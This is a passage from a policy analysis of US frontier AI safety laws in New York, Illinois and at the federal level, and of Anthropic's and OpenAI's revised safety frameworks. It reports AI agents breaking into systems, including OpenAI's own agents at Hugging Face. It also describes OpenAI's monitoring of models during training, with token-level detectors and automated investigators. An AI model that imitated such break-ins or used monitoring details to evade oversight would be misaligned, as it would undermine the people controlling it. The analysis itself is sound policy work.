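The ban was also easier to enforce than California's would have been. As under SB 1047, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation. But the Attorney General could also seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, even if no one had been harmed.

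Some later accounts by law firms make the bill sound stronger than it was. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describe a duty to hire an independent auditor every year, and Cooley's also describes protections for whistleblowers. The text that passed contains neither provision. Legislators may have dropped both when they amended the Senate bill on 3 June and again on 9 June.

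The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, and the Assembly passed it the same day. Its cosponsors included Republicans. The Senate margin was far wider than in the California Senate's final votes on SB 1047 and SB 53, even though SB 53 bans no releases. A release ban can evidently win a large majority in a legislature. But New York legislators know that the governor often has a bill rewritten before signing it, so a vote in June may commit them to less than it seems.

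### Hochul's counteroffer

The usual method is a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. The alternative is a veto. The RAISE Act did not reach Hochul until 9 December, almost six months after it passed.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the negotiation. Hochul opened with a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and she treated it as her best offer. The sponsors could not accept so much weakening, and for a time neither side moved. In the end the legislators accepted the California text as the base and won several changes to it:

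- Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, where SB 53 and Hochul's draft allowed 15 days.
- The deadline also starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain.
- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, where SB 53 asks only how the developer "approaches" it.
- A new state office oversees the law, with more authority than California's regulators have.

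They probably also won the higher penalty for repeat offenders, since Davis Wright Tremaine cites reports that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million. They lost the release ban and the coverage test based on computing costs.

In a short approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The criticism fits the release ban, which left "unreasonable risk" undefined. Legislators could have answered it by defining the term, for instance with a capability threshold, but the agreement removed the ban instead. Hochul does not mention the ban in the passages that the two law firms quote. She describes the changes as "certain clarifications", although the amendment repealed and replaced the whole article.

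Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote on X. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the law's alignment with California's as a step away from a patchwork of state rules.

The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also claimed a victory "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Gounardes told City & State that New York now had the strongest law in the country. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry wanted. Both statements are defensible as comparisons with California, but the sponsors had given up the only clause in their own bill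 that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

On paper, New York seems to have had a release ban in force for eight days in March 2026. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The ban can hardly have mattered, because the legislature had already voted to repeal it.

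### The two texts side by side

The New York State Senate's amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes its definitions of frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents from SB 53.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
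| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled at a cost above $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training |
| Harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Framework | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer handles ten matters |
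| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk | Those the developer's framework promises |
| Unreasonably risky deployment | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
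| Court orders against violations | Yes | Not provided for |

In place of the ban, the new law requires a large developer's framework to describe, among other topics, how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. City & State reported that developers would only have to give a warning in their safety plans, but the amendment does not require one. The nearest equivalent is the summary of catastrophic risk assessments that must accompany each new model.

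Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and that its filters often fail. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release. Under the amended law, a company that promised a safety committee review in its framework has to hold the review, but it has kept that promise even if the committee approves the release. The state can then act only if the framework prohibited such a release or the company misled the public about the risk.

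The words "in detail" may help a little, because New York's regulators can cite them against a vague framework. But a detailed account of a permissive policy would still satisfy the law.

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost their definition of an incident, so this success is also smaller than it looks. The June text covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of a model's controls, and a model acting without a user's request. Developers would have had to report any of these that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Under the new definition, which is California's, most incidents become reportable only after an injury or a death, so developers will rarely have anything to report.

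The change from computing costs to revenue affects which companies have the main duties. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and spent $300 million on training, but had sales of only $50 million, would have been a large developer under the June text. It would now have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, and the Attorney General could not seek the act's civil penalties against it. City & State notes that Chinese developers may also avoid the main duties because their revenue tends to be lower. The new test also covers some companies that the old one missed. A firm with $1 billion in revenue that trained one model above 10^26 operations for $60 million would have been exempt under the June text but is covered now.

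The maximum fines fell by 90%. Under the June text, a company that committed three violations could have owed up to $70 million ($10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others). It would now owe at most $7 million, compared with $3 million in California.

### An office in the Department of Financial Services

New York's main addition to the California model is a dedicated regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Cooley notes that the department already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it regulates, so it has some relevant experience.

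The office can make rules to implement the act, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring information after an incident or requiring frameworks to be sent directly to the office. SB 53 gives no agency comparable power. The New York office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask about stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt. It could not plausibly restore the release ban, because its rules must implement the act, which no longer sets a limit on risk.

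Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, a requirement with no equivalent in SB 53. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses in New York, its contacts for regulators and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years. A company with publicly traded shares lists only those who own at least half. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

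A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is the act's only remaining prohibition on deployment, and it depends on paperwork and a fee, not on what the model can do. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year.

Large developers fund the office through a fee. The department divides the cost of administering the act among them in proportional shares, though the statute does not specify how to set the proportions. New York may avoid some of the staffing problems of the EU's AI Office because the developers pay for each new employee.

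From 1 January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report will contain anonymized totals of the incidents the office has reviewed, other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that the office recommends. These recommendations will give the legislature a regular occasion to reconsider the release ban it gave up in 2025.

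The public will see little else of what the office learns. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasizes. The summaries of risks from internal use, which New York and California both require, are also exempt. The office can share both with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that state financial regulators already use, so that other states could benefit from reports they have no power to demand.

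Unlike California's SB 53, New York's amended act has no protections for whistleblowers, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes. The omission matters because neither state requires audits that might reveal a broken framework.

### Preparing for January 2027

Hochul announced plans for the new office in early 2026, as the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reported in February. Its full name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the first full-time appointment on 21 September, just over three months before the law takes effect. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director and will oversee the law's introduction.

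DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit, which is still hiring. The unit will also draft policy proposals. In September James's office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the missing whistleblower clause, but it does not protect workers from being fired.

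Hochul's position seems to have shifted since she negotiated the ban's removal. When she introduced Gilman, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, she said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would go further than the legislature's original bill.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. His AI law made him the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* names OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the super PAC's donors. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores by the 23 June vote. Bores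 warned that such spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, Newsday (2026) reported.

The attacks also brought Bores allies. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him and that opponents spent $8.15 million. He lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who had 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0% in the latest count AInauten cites.

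Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act, so it is hard to read the result as voters punishing a politician for regulating AI. His name comes directly after Bores's on the Assembly bill in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Nadler backed him, and NOTUS reports that a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. If these figures are right, outside groups spent slightly more for Bores than against him and for Lasher combined. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also rejected the idea that AI industry money had simply bought the result.

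Nationally, this spending appeared to achieve little for either side. Fortune (2026) put the total for AI-related super PACs at more than $50 million across 35 elections, with $22 million from groups that favor lighter regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that favor more. Bores's supporters would account for over two-thirds of the pro-regulation spending, which is far more help than most sponsors of state AI bills could expect.

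The clearest harm was to Bores, who led the effort. Leading the Future spent millions against him after Hochul had already negotiated away the release ban, so softening the act did not protect him. The group left Lasher alone, although he had put his name to the same bill with the ban included. A legislator with plans for higher office might conclude that voting for such a law, or even cosponsoring it, is safe, but that being its public face is risky.

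## Illinois and the federal challenge to state frontier AI laws

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but adds a yearly outside audit, which neither has. Pritzker signed it despite federal opposition to state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge such laws, and by June 2026 a bipartisan House draft would have overridden many of them.

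### What Illinois took from the other two states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to the same companies as California's SB 53, uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and requires a framework to cover the same ten matters. Its deadlines and penalties mostly follow New York's.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
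|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each matter | In detail, how it "handles" each matter | How it "approaches" each matter |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
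| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. As in New York, most incidents become reportable only after someone is hurt, so the short deadline matters less than it seems. Illinois also has no release ban and sets no acceptable level of risk.

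The Illinois act's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties apply a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). During 2027, therefore, only California and New York will require developers to follow their own frameworks. The act also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models, a restriction similar to the one Congress might place on states.

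### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's main section, which includes the company's duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that violates its framework.

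Illinois's audit requirement fills the largest gap in SB 53. It takes effect in 2028, two years before the audit requirement that California's legislators deleted from their bill would have. California may benefit too, because if a company uses the same framework in both states, a published finding that it broke the framework would give California's Attorney General a reason to investigate.

But the auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, so a developer that promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations" could release a dangerous model without filters and still pass. Audits make precise promises easier to enforce, which gives cautious legal departments another reason to keep promises vague.

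Illinois also needs people who can do the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objected that a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and a pool of certified assessors that do not yet exist. This objection applies less to the Illinois audit, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised requires less new science than measuring how dangerous its model is, and auditors have eighteen months to prepare.

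### Nearly unanimous votes and two company endorsements

The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it before the legislature passed it in May, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, but OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so endorsing a state law with mandatory audits was a considerable change for OpenAI.

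In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced an alternative bill that was more favorable to developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could have met the publication requirement by accepting the EU's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The act that Pritzker signed gives no such protection and leaves existing legal remedies in place, though it does not let private citizens sue for violations.

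Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. Developers are unlikely to build different models for different states, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have in effect set a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the act as part of "an emerging patchwork". For frontier models, "national standard" seems more accurate, since a company can meet most of the requirements of all three laws with one framework. But it will still have to deal with three sets of officials and keep track of each state's requirements and deadlines.

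### The December 2025 order and its task force

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, in the order he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

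The order does not cancel any state law. To block one, the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The conflict argument is weak while Congress has no frontier safety statute. The government might argue instead that a state law burdens commerce nationwide, or that compulsory disclosure violates a company's freedom of speech. A victory could free developers from some or all of the law's duties. Because the three laws share so much of their text, a ruling against one would put the others at risk.

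The Associated Press reported that, by mid-June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money. States had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, and some came from Republicans. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of the Illinois bill, described her state as "pretty independent."

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could do much more than the task force because it can preempt state law, meaning replace it with federal law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that did not fit the administration's policy. In the same recommendations, it advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). If Congress had done only what the White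 House asked, the state duties could have disappeared without a new regulator to replace the state officials.

Later proposals offered more in return for limiting state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from creating or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year.

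The duty to write and follow a framework would probably fall under that ban in all three states, because it governs how a company tests and secures a model before release. The states could perhaps defend their whistleblower protections as employment law and the reports that accompany a release as rules about sales. Illinois would lose the most, because its audits would be delayed. If the draft became law at the start of 2027, the ban would last until the start of 2030, and the audits would begin at least two years late. Federal audits would partly make up for this. The federal system that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be stricter in at least this respect, because neither law requires audits.

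The draft had leading critics in both parties, according to the Associated Press. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois could lose their disclosure and adherence duties, but the country would gain a substantive standard and something close to a release prohibition. Newsom had vetoed state versions of both, and Hochul had negotiated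 them out of New York's law. Someone who supported SB 1047 might reasonably accept that exchange, provided the federal power survived the negotiations and an agency was willing to use it.

The Senate draft was one of many AI proposals in Congress. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Ten days later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, with federal oversight of safety testing. They also insisted that states keep their ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

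### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to have strong internal controls, work with an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

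Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Neither their account nor Basu's mentions a capability threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. In that respect, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024.

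An accord of this kind has no legal effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, but it could help either side of the political debate over regulation. Opponents of regulation can cite it as proof that companies will police themselves, and Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have now accepted outside audits in principle, so they will find it harder to call the Illinois audit unreasonable. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

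Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The administration completed a second voluntary scheme in August. It asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House had still not published the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. This scheme does not displace the state laws either.

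### When a federal rule can replace a state one

California and Illinois have both prepared for federal rules they would welcome. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting critical safety incidents if that rule is equivalent to the state's. The provision covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish a framework and follow it under California law. Newsom promised to align the whole law with an equally protective federal standard, but the legislature would have to act for that to happen.

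Illinois goes further by letting a federal standard replace its entire act. The standard's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits must be at least roughly as strict as the state's, and it must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard declares this to the state, and from then on breaking that standard counts as breaking the Illinois act. Even a federal guidance document can qualify, so Illinois could fine a company for ignoring federal advice that carries no federal penalty.

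Neither of Trump's voluntary schemes seems close to qualifying. The accord's reported steps do not include incident reporting, and the August scheme is about early access to models. The House draft's audits might meet Illinois's requirements, but the draft would also stop the state from enforcing its framework rules. The state's provisions let it judge whether a federal rule is good enough and keep its own rule in force until one is. Preemption gives that decision to Congress, which could replace the state rules with weaker ones or with none.

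### Does being light protect a law?

Disclosure laws have arguably survived federal hostility because they require little of companies. The executive order targeted laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and a company that already publishes a framework can easily comply with SB 53. Disclosure laws also have supporters on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

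The federal proposals do not support this argument very well. The House draft would ban state laws according to what they regulate, so it would ban a law about developing models however light the law was. The White House's list of laws it would leave alone is also based on subject, and it covers fraud, consumers and children but not frontier safety. Illinois also fits the argument poorly, since it passed the heaviest of the three laws six months after the order, with the support of almost every Republican in its legislature.

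A better explanation for the state laws' survival is that Congress could not agree on what should replace them. That disagreement would have protected a stricter law from Congress just as well. The laws' light requirements do help explain why governors signed them and companies tolerated them. In a federal negotiation, those light requirements might be a disadvantage, because a state that would lose only disclosure and adherence duties has less reason to resist a bill that offers a duty of care and a power to block releases.

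## What happens when developers rewrite or are accused of breaking their own frameworks

The three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice depend on capability thresholds that developers set for themselves and can later change. Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened important promises since 2025, and critics have accused OpenAI of breaking others.

### What the laws require when a framework changes

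Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law sets no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently raise its threshold for biological weapons and justify the change by saying that its competitors use a higher one.

The 30 days start when the company makes the change, so the public may learn of it only after a release. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that exceeds the old threshold, and publish the new framework on 31 March. This would carry some legal risk under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, since the outdated framework would stay on the company's website until then.

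New York based its act on the California text, and the changes its legislators negotiated do not appear to have altered the rule on amending frameworks. The state's new office, DIGIT, could require developers to send it their frameworks directly, so it might learn of changes earlier.

The EU's Code requires a provider that changes its framework to record what it changed and why, and to give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. The provider must also check regularly whether the framework is still adequate and whether the provider has followed it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the Code. In it, the company promises a plan to fix any breach of the Code that this check reveals, but makes no such promise for SB 53.

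None of these laws lets a regulator veto a weaker threshold before it takes effect. In California and New York, the state's Attorney General would also have little basis to object afterward, because neither law sets a level of risk to compare the threshold with. In the EU, however, the AI Office could argue that a weakened threshold no longer meets the Code, which requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and "appropriate" risk tiers. The Commission could then use its powers under the AI Act to order the provider to reduce the risk.

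The companies also have their own rules for changing their frameworks. Anthropic publishes a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect. Its board must approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. OpenAI gives itself the full 30 days to publish changes to its legal framework. It presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight", but the document does not explicitly give the committee a veto.

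### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer made that commitment a general rule.

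The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shortens the entries for the four thresholds in version 3.0.

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
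| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend the current protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behavior, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this |
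| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither states, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of measures it will take, while its recommendations describe results to achieve. Anthropic can therefore carry out its whole plan and still have a model that is too dangerous by the standard it recommends. It expects to meet that standard in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it.

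Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

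Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that Anthropic says prompted the change. Both also cover only "highly capable" models, a term that refers to the fourth row of the table, so a model that could help build a biological weapon but could not greatly speed up research would trigger neither.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened. METR once proposed an escape clause for such a case, and the new policy more or less makes that exception the default.

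Anthropic also says in its announcement that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. It cites a RAND report that describes security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

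Instead of the general promise, the company now publishes safety goals that it grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI systems already pose. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

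Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such commitment by an AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the promise if Anthropic can't. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is reasonable, but the company also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. The promise was most valuable as a commitment to make a sacrifice when the time came, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had to make one.

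Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One change gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Another added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to, but this is a statement of intention, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

Other changes concerned the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress itself, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if AI tools kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have fallen to half that, they would have doubled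 the pace without the model crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's reason for this is plausible, since the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But the threshold also determines when the remaining promises to delay apply, and the company narrowed or clarified it twice in four months as its models were approaching it. In February the company wrote that ruling out that its models had met an earlier version was "becoming increasingly difficult". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revises a threshold like this because it was badly written or because meeting it would be inconvenient.

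### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had tied its safeguards to its competitors' behavior ten months before Anthropic did. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

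Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, but it omits the conditions. The clause is also narrower than Anthropic's later change, because OpenAI's safeguards remain the default and a rival's conduct only allows an exception. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether every condition is met. If several companies had such clauses, they could also lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly more careful than the company that moved before it.

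Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, whereas the new framework allowed it to release models rated High with suitable safeguards. Part of this change is in how OpenAI scores risk, and the old and new methods can lead to the same decision. OpenAI used to rate the risk that remained after safeguards, but now it rates a model's capabilities first and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

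In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found the new structure clearer than the old one and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". For a legal duty to follow the framework, this omission matters more than the clause about rivals, because a regulator cannot easily show that a company fell short of an unstated standard.

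The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracked. The company planned to deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that usage rules would not address a model at the first framework's Critical level, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

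The EU's Code partly reversed this decision, because harmful manipulation is one of its four compulsory risks and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore includes it. However, the company calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires risk tiers for all four risks, but the published document lists none for manipulation and three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, since the public document is only a summary for EU purposes.

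### The 2026 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in a post that it would change its framework again. It was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents in July and to the possibility, announced on 7 August, that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that developing and testing a model inside the company was becoming more dangerous, and that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The post described new safeguards but did not include a new framework.

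The main addition is monitoring during training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

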